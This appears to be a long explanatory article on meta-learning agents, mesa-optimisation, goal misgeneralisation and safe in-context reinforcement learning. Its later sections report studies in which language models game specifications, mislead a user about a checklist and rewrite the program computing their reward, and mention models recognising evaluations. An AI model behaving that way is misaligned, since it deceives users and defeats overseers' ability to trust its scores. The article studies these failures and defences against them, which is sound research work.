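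Another test, the two-step task, checks whether an agent acts from habit or uses the task's structure. The agent first chooses action A or action B. A leads to state 1 80% of the time and to state 2 otherwise, while B does the reverse. Each state gives a reward with a probability that changes from time to time. Suppose the agent chooses A, happens to reach state 2, and gets a reward. A simple habit learner becomes more likely to repeat A because a reward followed it, whereas an agent that uses the structure becomes more likely to choose B, which leads to state 2 more often.

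The frozen network behaved in the second way. Its reward prediction errors also closely followed those of a planning algorithm (r² = 0.89) and were unrelated to those of a habit learner, although this comparison used only one of eight trained networks.

This is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. As long as the usual routes stay the same, the agent needs only a running estimate of which state gives more reward and a fixed rule to choose A when state 1 is better and B when state 2 is. Outer training can build that rule into the weights. The agent can then make the same choices as one that plans, without looking ahead itself.

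In a third test, Wang and colleagues intervened on their network in a way modelled on an earlier animal experiment. When researchers blocked dopamine as food arrived from one lever, the animals came to prefer that lever less. When they stimulated dopamine after a lever had failed to deliver food, the animals came to prefer it more. Wang and colleagues altered the matching input to their network and saw similar shifts. The network's weights were frozen, so the false signal worked by changing the evidence in its memory rather than its connections.

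The simulations show that the theory can account for a wide range of findings. They don't establish that brains work this way, because the researchers looked for matching patterns rather than precise fits and, in most of the simulations, modelled the whole prefrontal cortex as one uniform network. The researchers also proposed tests that could count against the theory. For example, if the theory is right, disrupting dopamine signals early in training should prevent animals from learning to use the structure of the two-step task.

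### The dispute over what emerged

Matthew Botvinick, one of the researchers, later said in an interview that a second learning algorithm had seemed to emerge "out of thin air". In 2020, Adam Scholl wrote a commentary on the interview and the paper for AI safety researchers. He read the results as a relatively clear example of mesa-optimisation, and as tentative evidence that training has a strong tendency to produce it. By Botvinick's account, the researchers had not been trying to build a learner. The conditions also seemed very general: a network with memory, reinforcement learning, and a series of related tasks.

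Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that basic theory predicts the result, because a good policy for a slot machine has to depend on past payouts and reinforcement learning usually finds good policies for such simple games. He was willing to call the learned policy a learning algorithm, but objected to treating it as news about mesa-optimisation. If the term means that the weights encode a search, good play on slot machines is almost no evidence of it. If it means only that a trained policy can learn without weight changes, any generally intelligent agent would qualify, and the experiment gives little reason to think mesa-optimisation more likely than before.

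Evan Hubinger agreed that the findings were not new and were not evidence about internal structure. In his 2019 paper, he had stayed neutral on whether existing systems were mesa-optimisers because it is so hard to tell whether a network is searching.

Scholl gave several answers:

- **The surprise.** If the result was obvious, he asked, why did researchers with a record of machine-learning papers find it surprising? Shah had no explanation and accepted this as evidence against his claim that it would be obvious to specialists. But their surprise says more about expectations in the field than about the network.
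- **The maze.** Scholl found it hard to see how Duan and colleagues' agent could find its target quickly without something that deserved the name "search". Here the word has two meanings. A robot vacuum cleaner that follows the walls searches a room for dirt, but it doesn't search through possible plans.
- **Look-ahead.** He also cited the two-step task, which earlier researchers had used to detect planning. As shown above, a running estimate and a fixed rule can produce the same choices.
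- **The brain.** People can plan. If the prefrontal cortex learned to do so under dopamine training, similar training in a large enough network might also produce a planner. This argument doesn't depend on how a small network plays slot machines, so Shah's reply leaves it standing. But it does depend on a theory of the brain that still needed testing.

Scholl was also puzzled that Hubinger could call RL² the closest thing to a mesa-optimiser while denying that the results were evidence for mesa-optimisation. The two statements are compatible because RL² can be the closest known candidate, and so a good place to look for a search, before anyone has checked whether it performs one.

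Another participant raised a concern that applies whichever side is right. Some safety claims depend on an agent lacking a capability. An agent that only works out which familiar task it faces may never acquire that capability, but one that can learn something new might acquire it after its last test. Shah's argument implies that part of this problem is unavoidable, because any good agent facing hidden facts will behave differently after different histories.

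### Three rules for one slot-machine agent

The two-lever agent shows why its choices cannot settle the dispute. At least three kinds of rule could produce them:

| Rule | What it keeps | How it picks a lever |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup of counts | Wins and losses on each lever, and the number of pulls left | It retrieves the lever stored for that case |
| Bayesian update | Estimates of both payout rates and their uncertainty, and the number of pulls left | It applies a fixed formula to them |
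| Explicit search | The same as the Bayesian update | It works through possible future pulls and takes the first step of the best plan |

Take the earlier case in which the left lever has paid 10 times in 18 pulls, the right lever is untried, and two pulls remain. If the table and the formula are good, all three agents pull the right lever. The first looks up this case in its table and finds "right". The second uses a formula that adds enough for the untried lever's uncertainty to put it ahead. The third searches and finds that trying the right lever first has the slightly higher expected total. If outer training has made each agent optimal, they will all earn the same expected reward after every possible history, so we can't tell them apart by their scores in this game.

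Behaviour does rule out cruder strategies. An agent that usually repeats whichever option gave the best rewards in the last ten pulls, and otherwise picks at random, would keep wasting pulls until the end of the trial. The trained networks came too close to the optimal method to be using such a strategy.

The network's size is another clue. A complete table for 100 pulls needs about 4.4 million entries, one for each combination of wins and losses that can arise before a pull. The 48-unit LSTM from the 2016 experiments has only about 10,000 weights, so it can't store every entry separately and must exploit regularities among them. A thorough search is also hard to fit, because looking ten pulls ahead involves 1,001 distinct sets of counts and the network has just one update between pulls in which to evaluate them. Something like a compressed Bayesian update is the most plausible of the three.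 This agrees with Mikulik and colleagues' finding that the memory states of similar networks translate well into those of an optimal agent.

To go beyond plausibility, a developer has to look inside:

| Observation | Lookup | Bayesian update | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent improves with frozen weights | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| A miss matters less later in the trial | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| A probe can read the counts from memory | Fits | Fits | Fits |
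| Changing an internal payout estimate shifts choices in the same way after many different histories | Unexpected | Fits | Fits |
| More computing time before a pull improves the choice | Unexpected | Unexpected | Fits |
| Changing an internal forecast of a later pull changes the present choice, with the record of past pulls untouched | Unexpected | Unexpected | Fits |

A Bayesian update makes a precise prediction about the activations. If the agent has pulled a lever n times and the next payout is x, which is 0 or 1, then

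new estimate = old estimate + (x − old estimate) / (n + 3)

The first result moves the estimate a third of the way to the payout, and the twenty-first moves it only a twenty-third of the way. A developer can look for a quantity in the activations that changes in such shrinking steps, then raise it artificially. If the agent then favours the lever, and later misses weaken that preference at the expected rate, the network is using the quantity as an estimate. Plots comparing network states with ideal belief states, such as those by Kuo and colleagues, can suggest where to look, but they can't replace the intervention.

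The table also shows a weakness in the definition. Read literally, it covers an agent that stores two payout estimates and takes the higher one, because that agent has searched two options using an explicit score. If that counts, almost any agent with value estimates is a mesa-optimiser, and the label is of little use to a developer. A developer would learn more by finding out how many options the agent compares, how far ahead it looks, and whether it can evaluate plans it has never tried. What the agent scores also matters, because a search for the best explanation of past payouts carries less risk than a search for the actions with the best consequences in the world. The usual worries about optimisers, such as power-seeking, concern the second kind of search.

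### Search inside trained networks

An agent has little reason to plan in detail when playing slot machines, but it does in Sokoban, where a careless push can leave a box permanently stuck. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent Sokoban agent called DRC. Its training was model-free, meaning its designers gave it neither a planning procedure nor a model of the game.

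Bush and colleagues first used probes to find activations that represented concepts useful for planning. They then followed how plans formed in those activations and found that altering the plans changed the agent's behaviour. The slot-machine studies lack this kind of evidence from intervention. During training, the plans emerged at the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computing time. The planning procedure strongly resembled a bidirectional search that extends many paths in parallel from both ends. Bush and colleagues describe their work as the first mechanistic evidence that model-free agents can learn to plan.

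In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced such a procedure to the weights of a convolutional recurrent network, also trained on Sokoban without a built-in planner. The network stores future moves in specific groups of activations, which the researchers call path channels. Some of its weights encode how each move changes a position, and so form part of a learned model of the game. These weights extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. When a path meets an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another path can replace it.

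Together, these studies are strong evidence that training for reward alone can produce something close to search, and not only stored habits, at least in Sokoban. It is less clear whether these networks meet the 2019 definition, because that depends on whether the activations that favour one path over another count as an explicitly represented objective. Taufeeque and colleagues call the algorithm "planning-like" and describe their reverse-engineering as partial.

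The results also don't carry over directly to meta-learners. A Sokoban agent can see the whole board, so its memory can hold a plan in progress without any evidence about a hidden task. An agent that adapts needs both, so a developer who finds changing activations has to work out whether they represent a plan or evidence about the task.

*From Memories to Maps* (2025) examined an agent that does adapt, a transformer trained to learn new planning tasks in context. The tasks were modelled on rodent behaviour. The transformer stored intermediate results in its memory alongside its raw experience and retrieved them when it had to decide. This strategy matched neither of the standard categories, model-free learning and model-based planning.

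An agent that does part of its planning in advance could be mistaken for a lookup table by an inspector who examines only the moment of choice. For example, a robot cook might combine separate trips around a kitchen into a route from the cupboard to the hob long before anyone asks for a meal. Deleting the record of those trips would not necessarily delete the route. To find out which the agent relies on, the developer would have to remove the raw observations and the stored results separately and compare what the agent does in each case.

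Probes find only the concepts that researchers choose to test for. Bush and colleagues had a good idea of what a Sokoban plan should look like, but a developer testing a kitchen robot may not. If the developer finds no plan, the robot may still represent its plans in a form that nobody thought to look for. Giving the robot extra computing time before it acts is an easy check that doesn't require guessing the form. If its choices improve, the developer has a reason to look harder, though the improvement alone doesn't prove that the robot is searching.

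## Checking what goal the agent pursues

An agent can pursue the wrong goal whether or not it searches among plans, so a developer can check for one without first understanding how the network works internally. Adaptation can make a wrong goal more dangerous. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that plans with two learned models, one predicting what its actions will cause and the other how much reward will follow. If the reward model is biased, improving the model of what actions cause makes the agent better at reaching the wrong result. Similarly, a robot cook with a wrong goal could do little harm on its first day but much more in its third week, after it has learned its way around the kitchen.

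### Three goals that look alike in training

Suppose developers train a robot to boil water in simulated kitchens. Each kitchen has two hobs, and the robot has to find out which one works. When the water boils, a green light on the hob turns on and the simulator gives the robot a reward of 1 as an input at its next step. After training, the robot quickly finds the working hob and keeps using it.

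The robot might be pursuing the boiling water (the intended outcome), the green light that always coincided with reward, or the reward input itself, regardless of what produces it. In training, the three always occur together, so a robot pursuing any of them earns the same return. Outer training compares policies only by their return, so it cannot favour one of these goals over the others. Which goal the network learns then depends on which is easiest to learn and on the random starting point.

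Developers of an RL² agent have to consider all three possibilities because the agent receives its reward as an input. A policy that doesn't receive this input can't pursue it in deployment.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a new setting competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in that setting, which excludes failures of competence. Their definition depends only on behaviour, so the agent doesn't need to have a mesa-objective. Goal misgeneralisation differs from specification gaming, or reward hacking, in which the agent scores well by doing something its designers didn't want, because the reward was wrong. An agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly even by the reward used to train it.

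### Agents without memory that pursued a cue

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). They trained agents on video games in which something other than the goal was also correlated with reward, then changed the games to break that correlation.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
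|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin can be anywhere reachable | Ran to the end and generally ignored the coin |
| Maze, first version | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese can be anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze, second version | The target is a yellow line | The maze has a red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
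| Keys and Chests | There are twice as many chests as keys, and only opening chests earns reward | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

These agents had no memory and received no reward input; each chose its action from the current image. The results therefore show that a cue can take the place of a goal, but they don't show whether an agent that observed its own rewards would have noticed the difference.

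The CoinRun agent failed even though it trained on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin in the same place. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it far more often. The training data may also not contain the right answer. In the second maze experiment, no training maze showed whether colour or shape mattered, so only the designers could say whether choosing the gem was a mistake.

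The CoinRun agent's behaviour fitted both "move right" and "go to the end wall", so the researchers made the wall passable to find out which cue it followed. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall. However, the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest predictions just before the wall. The part that chooses actions and the part that predicts reward had learned different cues, so a developer who inferred the agent's goal from the predictions would have been wrong.

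Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal way to tell a wrong goal from incompetence. It compares two explanations of an agent's route τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R P(R) · p(τ | R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d P(d) · p(τ | d)

Here R ranges over possible goals and d over simple rules that respond only to what is directly ahead. If reward is low but a goal explains the behavior better than a simple rule does, the agent is competently pursuing something else. In a small grid, a route to the goal's old position had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the goal explanation and 30 under the simple-rule explanation, so a goal explained it much better. For a route that mostly wandered, the figures were 72 and 69, which slightly favors a simple rule. The researchers scripted these routes to be clear cases, and they note that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

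### An agent with memory that ignored its penalties

Shah and colleagues describe the most relevant case for an adapting agent. In a 3D world, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every trial. It gained reward for each correct sphere, lost reward for each wrong one, and received its past reward as an input. In training, a partner that knew the order sometimes led the way, then disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order.

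The researchers then gave the agent a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following the partner and collecting penalties, and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the paper that introduced the agent, reports that it even repeated the wrong route after the partner had gone. Its memory worked, but it retained the bad demonstration and didn't use the penalties as evidence that it should stop.

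Nobody designed that failure, but Shah and colleagues deliberately built other examples, including two that matter for behaviour after adaptation. In one, they gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic with unknown quantities. In each example, the model asked for the values of exactly two unknowns before answering. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" The examples fitted the goal of always asking at least one question. Gopher's weights were fixed, so it picked up this goal from its context, after training had ended.

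In the other example, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem. By destroying the monsters, the first agent had created a situation where shields no longer helped it earn reward, and a 25-step test would not have revealed the problem.

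### Searching for tasks that expose a wrong goal

A few levels with the coin elsewhere helped the CoinRun agent, but the researchers knew which levels to add. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied whether training can find such tasks itself. Their method uses regret, the gap between the best possible return on a task θ and the return of the agent's policy π:

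G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

V is the expected return, and the maximum is over all policies π′. A task is "distinguishing" if an agent that pursues the cue in it can fall more than C short of the best return.

Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed set of tasks. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and distinguishing tasks make up a share α of training, an agent that pursues the cue loses at most α on average. So if α is at most ε, training that stops within ε of the best average can produce this agent. If a share β of the deployment tasks are distinguishing, the agent can lose more than βC in deployment. This is the first of the paper's two theorems.

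Minimax regret training instead looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest:

min over π of [max over Λ of G(π; Λ)]

Here an adversary chooses Λ, a distribution of tasks, to maximize the agent's regret. If a mouse always runs to the corner of a maze, the adversary can choose mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so the mouse has to learn to pursue the cheese. When the agent can see which task it faces, some policy has zero regret on every task. Any policy with regret of at most ε on every task also has regret of at most ε on every distribution of tasks, including the one in deployment. This second theorem holds even if nobody knows what the cue is.

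For a memory-based agent, the task is partly hidden, so zero regret may be impossible. In the earlier game with two boxes and a safe option worth 0.6, a player with only one attempt cannot keep worst-case regret below 0.4, because an informed player would get 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that a similar guarantee holds once we allow for this unavoidable regret. But an agent could then pursue a wrong goal, with regret of up to 0.4 on some other task, and still meet the guarantee.

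The experiments used three grid worlds and, again, agents without memory. The cheese was usually in a corner in the first world and usually on a dish in the second. The third world was a version of Keys and Chests. With ordinary training, agents learned the wrong goal unless levels that distinguished it from the intended goal made up about 10% of training in the first and third worlds, or about 1% in the second.

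The regret-based methods needed fewer distinguishing levels. One of them, PLR⊥, stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also edits stored levels to make new ones. In the corner world, every regret-based version learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. Given the true best score for each level, ACCEL performed well in all three worlds, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

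The methods still failed in two kinds of case:

- **No distinguishing levels to find.** An adversary that only replays levels cannot use a kind of level it has never drawn. ACCEL had the same problem when its edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When they could, it succeeded even without any such levels in the original set.
- **A poor estimate of regret.** The true best score is usually unknown, so the practical version uses the highest score the agent has ever achieved on the level. If the agent has never opened more than one of three chests and now opens one, its estimated regret is zero. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests.

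Both theorems also assume that the reward is correct on the distinguishing tasks. If the designers got the reward wrong on those tasks, the adversary will train the agent on that mistake.

### How repeated feedback can lead to gaming

A wrong reward can also change behaviour within a trial. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter et al., 2024) tested four OpenAI models without updating their weights. The model received a score after each attempt at a task. If the score was too low, the researchers asked the model to reflect on how to improve and try again, with its earlier attempts and reflections still in its context.

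In the main task, a user wanted to know whether a checklist was complete. It wasn't, but only a misleading report could earn a high score. GPT-4o mini never gamed this task in more than 10,000 single attempts, but it did so in 2% of trials with repeated feedback. The other models' rates rose from near zero (0.2% for GPT-4o and 1.1% for o1-mini) to as much as 97%. More attempts explain only a small part of this increase, because ten independent attempts at a rate of 1.1% would produce gaming in about 10% of trials.

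In the most serious task, the model could alter the program that computed its reward. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never did this with feedback alone. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on high-scoring attempts at the other tasks, all of which involved gaming. In two of the three runs that used attempts from the feedback trials, the fine-tuned model very occasionally altered its reward. It never did so after fine-tuning on single attempts, although these experiments were small.

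The results show that feedback can lead a model to a strategy it would almost never try at first. They are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use, because honest work could not earn a high score in these tasks. The researchers also asked the models to improve their scores, so a model may have been following that request rather than pursuing reward for its own sake.

Later studies found related behaviour in newer models. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models in eight settings, including customer service, sales and programming. Every leading model they tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. In four pairs of open models, gaming was 32% to 170% more frequent after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Telling a model not to exploit a particular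 flaw, or allowing it to give up, reduced gaming but didn't eliminate it. These figures cover gaming in general, and most of the settings did not involve repeated feedback on one problem.

In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied feedback directly. Models wrote a program, saw the result of one failed test, and revised the program over several turns. They swapped the expected answers of two tests, so that a correct program would fail both. The share of correct programs fell over the turns for all six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

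For most models, the most common error was to drift from the original problem to a different one that seemed to fit the incorrect test. This looks like a mistaken belief about the task, but a model whose only goal was to pass the test could have made the same changes. We can't infer a model's goal just from seeing that it follows bad feedback.

### A test that separates the three goals

In the water-boiling example, a tester can distinguish these explanations by using a simulator to break the links between the boiling water, the green light and the reward input. The tester can then see which one the robot pursues.

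1. Start a normal trial in which hob A works. Let the robot use the hobs a few times, then save its memory state and the state of the kitchen.
2. Make five copies. In the first, leave everything as it was. In the next three, move one thing to hob B, so that using B produces the boiling water, the light or the reward, while A still produces the other two. In the last copy, move all three.
3. In each copy, make the robot use both hobs several times so that it can observe any change. Then let it choose freely.
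4. Repeat the test from a memory state saved late in the trial.
5. Repeat everything in many kitchens, with A on the left in half of them, and with agents from several training runs.

Each goal predicts a different pattern of choices:

| What moves to hob B | Robot pursuing boiling water | Robot pursuing the light | Robot pursuing the reward input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A | A | A |
| The boiling water | **B** | A | A |
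| The light | A | **B** | A |
| The reward input | A | A | **B** |
| All three | **B** | **B** | **B** |

The robots start as copies so that their histories are identical up to the change. With 20 kitchens per condition, a robot choosing at random would pick B in 15 or more of them only about 2% of the time.

The last row checks whether the robot has had enough time to respond. Suppose the robot pursues the reward input and estimates each hob's success rate as (successes + 1) / (uses + 2). Hob A has given a reward in 40 of 50 uses and hob B in none of five. The reward then moves to B, and A never gives one again. The robot needs 11 more uses of each hob before B looks better, so a tester who stopped after five would wrongly conclude that it isn't pursuing the reward input. If the robot hasn't switched when all three things move, the tester has to run the test longer or introduce two new hobs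 that the robot has no record of.

Comparing early and late choices shows what adaptation has changed:

| What the robot follows early | What it follows late | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The light | The boiling water | It used the light as a first guess, and experience corrected it |
| The light | The light | The light is its goal, or it trusts the light too much to learn otherwise |
| The boiling water | The reward input | Feedback during the trial has taught it to follow the number |

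Several patterns remain ambiguous. For example, a robot that follows whichever hob produces at least two of the three things will stay with A when any one of them moves and switch only when all three move. The tester could then offer three hobs, each producing only one of the things, to see which the robot prefers.

A harder problem is that a robot could pursue boiling water and still follow its reward input, because in training the reward was excellent evidence that the water had boiled. The tester can make the water easy to see, then let the robot observe many cases in which the reward input is 1 but the water stays cold. A robot that wants boiling water should gradually stop trusting the reward input. If it doesn't, it may want the reward input itself, or it may be unable to learn that a reward can be wrong. If the robot cannot observe the outcome, as with a payout it knows only through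 its reward input, its choices cannot show which goal it pursues.

The test covers only the cues that the tester thought of, and "green light" may itself be too broad, as "end of the level" was in CoinRun. The test also puts the robot in situations that never occurred in training. The robot's choices there are evidence about how it generalises, but it could choose differently in another situation where the same goals conflict.

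For a language-model agent that writes programs, the outcome could be a working program, the cue a passed public test, and the reward input a score shown in its context. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests measuring how much a model favours a grader's preferences over the developer's intent. It also reports that training on tasks with exploitable rewards can increase reward-seeking, so the measure could help developers find the parts of training that reward unintended behaviour. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models sometimes mention that they are being evaluated, and a model that recognises the test may choose differently in deployment.

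### When feedback could correct a wrong goal

An agent that learns from feedback may also correct a wrong goal sooner than a fixed policy would. The CoinRun agent will run past the coin on every new level as long as its weights stay the same. An agent with memory and a reward input could discover that reaching the end of the level gives no reward and go back for the coin. Shah and colleagues wanted the sphere agent to behave this way: to follow the bad partner at first, notice the penalty, and start exploring.

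For that to happen, training has to include cases in which the cue fails. Suppose one training partner in 1,000 led the agent to the wrong spheres, so that every step earned a penalty. With a good partner, the agent's own mistakes earned it a penalty on 5% of steps. For an ideal learner, each penalty then multiplies the odds that its partner is bad by 20. The probability is about 2% after one penalty, 29% after two and 89% after three. If no training partner was ever wrong, the probability stays at zero, and the learner attributes every penalty to its own mistakes. The cultural-transmission researchers therefore suggest training with partners whose objectives differ from the agent's, so that it learns whom to follow.

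Feedback must also reach the agent in deployment and reflect the intended outcome. In a simulator, feedback on whether the water has boiled can come directly from the simulated state, but in a home it would have to come from a sensor or a person, and either can be wrong. An agent that readily corrects itself in response to feedback will also do so when the feedback is wrong.

Chen, Chen and colleagues measured this trade-off by training two copies of the small model Qwen3 8B, one with examples of wrong feedback and one without. On problems with misleading tests, the first copy's share of correct programs rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over the revisions, while the second's fell from 47.0% to 41.4%. But the first copy did slightly worse on a separate set of problems with ordinary tests. The researchers think it had become less likely to act on feedback when problems were hard or unfamiliar.

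Finally, the agent has to survive its mistakes. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward by cutting down trees, which regrew more slowly when few were left. The agent kept updating its weights, so it could learn from its failures. It became good at cutting trees, usually cut down every one, and learned to cut sustainably only after a long period with almost no reward. In a version where trees could not regrow once they were all gone, it still cut down the last one, and further learning could not help. A developer can check for this problem by counting how many mistakes the robot makes in the separation test before it switches hobs, then considering whether a real kitchen could withstand that many.

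## Limiting harm during and after adaptation

A robot cook with the right goal can still do harm. It may start a fire while learning how a new kitchen works, or weeks of experience may lead it to behave in ways its developers never tested. Developers can reduce the first danger by changing how the agent trains and chooses actions. To reduce the second, they have to test the agent after it has adapted and limit what it remembers.

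### Why an agent takes dangerous chances

Suppose a kitchen has an old hob, worth 1 unit per meal, and a new one, worth 1.5 units if it works. In 1% of training kitchens, the new hob is faulty and its first use starts a fire that costs C units. Each trial lasts ten meals, and after a fire the robot cooks the other nine on the old hob. A robot that never tries the new hob earns 10 units. One that starts with the new hob earns an average of

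0.99 × 15 + 0.01 × (9 − C) = 14.94 − 0.01C

Trying the new hob is therefore the better policy whenever C is below 494. If the developers set the penalty at 100, the best agent tries every new hob, even if a real fire would cause 10,000 units of damage. It would also try every new hob if the penalty were the full 10,000 but only one training kitchen in 10,000 had the fault, however common the fault is in real homes.

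This agent is risk-neutral, meaning it considers only the average return and not how widely returns vary. Ordinary meta-learning trains agents to be this way.

### Training an agent to avoid risk

Ortega and colleagues suggested in 2019 that the task probabilities be adjusted to the agent's results, which can make an agent more cautious. In the hob example, developers could draw ten kitchens at a time and train on the one where the agent scores lowest. An agent that tries every new hob would then encounter a fault in 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of its training trials. Trying the hob would be worthwhile only if C were below about 46.

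Caution reduces reward when the danger is mild. If a fire really reduces reward by 50 units, the cautious robot gives up about 4.4 units per trial by avoiding the new hob.

Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, developed a related method that changes the outcomes within a task. Let T(o | a) be the true probability of outcome o after action a. During training, the environment instead produces outcomes with probability

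ρ(o | a) = T(o | a) · exp(βV(o)) / Z

Here V(o) is the agent's current estimate of how good the outcome is, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A negative β makes bad outcomes more common than they really are. When β is small, the agent learns to value an action at approximately

mean of V + β × variance of V

so it marks down actions with widely varying results. For example, take a gamble that wins or loses 1 unit with equal probability. With β = −0.5, the agent loses 73% of the time in training and learns to value the gamble at −0.46, close to the formula's −0.5. It will then prefer a certain payoff of 0, which a risk-neutral agent would consider equally good.

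To make the agent cautious, the training program draws several possible next states from the simulator and favours those the agent values least. This works when chance decides what happens after an action. But if a hidden fault decides whether the hob catches fire, every draw in that kitchen gives the same result. Developers then have to change how often faulty kitchens appear, as in the 2019 proposal. Neither method helps with a harm the simulator never produces.

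### When the agent does not know the odds

A risk-averse agent still relies on the odds it learned in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where they are not. In one example, a player draws a marble from one of two boxes. Every marble in the left box pays 0, while the right box contains blue marbles whose payoff the player doesn't know. A Bayes-optimal agent assigns a prior to the unknown payoff. If that prior makes −1, 0 and 1 equally likely, the agent is indifferent between the boxes. An ambiguity-averse agent considers several priors, values each box by its expected payoff under the worst one, and takes the left box.

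To train such an agent, the researchers used an ensemble, a group of agents trained on the same familiar tasks from different random starting points. The members learn similar values for familiar situations but tend to disagree about unfamiliar ones. A top-level agent then trains on the familiar tasks and some unfamiliar ones. It receives the ensemble's value estimates instead of a description of the situation, so it can't memorise which unfamiliar situations were dangerous and instead learns how to act when the members disagree. It becomes cautious if disagreement usually led to low rewards in training, and bold if it usually led to high ones.

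In simple decision-making experiments, the two training methods made agents sensitive to risk and ambiguity. The ensemble's caution should also fade as its members learn about a new situation and their estimates converge. The main weakness is that the members can agree on a wrong answer. If every member trained only in kitchens with safe hobs, they may all predict that a faulty hob is safe, and their agreement will give the top-level agent no reason for caution.

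### Giving harm its own budget

When harm is part of the reward, the developer has to decide how much reward makes up for a given harm, such as how many good meals are worth one fire. The developer can instead record harm separately, as a cost, and set a limit on it. This turns the task into a constrained Markov decision process, in which each action produces both a reward and a cost.

*MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early method for learning about safety across environments. It trains a safety critic, a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a safety violation, on recorded data from robots with different dynamics, including many accidents. MESA then adapts the critic to a new environment with a few gradient steps on a small set of recordings from there. When the estimated risk is too high, a separate recovery policy takes control. In simulations,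 MESA reduced violations in unseen environments by up to a factor of two. However, it adapts by changing weights, and someone has to supply recordings from the new environment before the robot starts work.

Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same problem for agents with frozen weights. Their agent, SCARED, receives its past costs along with its past rewards, as well as a cost budget δ for each episode. Training aims to

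maximise E[Σₖ Gₖ] subject to E[Cₖ] ≤ δ for every episode k

where Gₖ and Cₖ are the total reward and cost of episode k. The training program penalises only the episodes that go over budget, and it raises the penalty for as long as the costliest episode does so. Moeini and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the points where this procedure comes to rest are exactly the best policies that stay within the budget.

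The proof doesn't guarantee that a trained network will stay within the budget on new tasks. The budget also limits only the average cost, so a 1% chance of a disaster that costs 100 units fits within a budget of 1.

### The Q-Barrier shield

SCARED's budget influences its choices only through what the network learned in training. The frozen policy may still choose an action that is likely to exceed the budget. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added a check before each action:

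1. Summarise the current state and the agent's history as a list of numbers.
2. Subtract the costs so far in this episode from the budget. This gives the remaining budget B.
3. List the candidate actions. If there are only a few possible actions, use them all. If actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, draw eight from the SCARED policy.
4. For each candidate, have four trained critics predict the total cost from now to the end of the episode, and keep the highest prediction, Q⁺.
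5. Calculate the margin b = B − Q⁺. If b is negative, multiply the candidate's weight by eᵇ.
6. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and draw an action.

A candidate's initial weight is its probability under the policy, or 1 if the program drew it from the policy in step 3. All network weights stay fixed, but the predictions change as the history grows.

Suppose the remaining budget is 3, and the policy gives three actions probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Their predicted costs are 5, 2 and 1. Only the first action exceeds the budget. Its margin is −2, so its weight falls from 0.60 to 0.08. After rescaling, the probabilities are 17%, 62% and 21%. The shield makes the costly action less likely but doesn't forbid it. A hard version removes every action that exceeds the budget, or takes the one with the lowest predicted cost if they all do. The two versions performed similarly in most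 tests.

### What the shield guarantees

The main theorem limits how much the margin can shrink in one step:

best margin at the next step ≥ margin of the chosen action − e − Lε

The best margin is that of the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. The term e is how far the critics' prediction falls below the cost of this step plus their lowest prediction for the next step. The theorem assumes that a learned model predicts the next summary of the history with an error of at most ε, and that the predicted cost changes by at most L per unit of change in that summary.

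These errors add up over an episode. If the best margin is at least zero at the start, the episode can exceed its budget by at most the sum, over all steps, of e + Lε plus the difference between the chosen action's predicted cost and the lowest predicted cost among the candidates. In a 200-step episode, a total of 0.05 per step would allow the episode to exceed its budget by up to 10 units.

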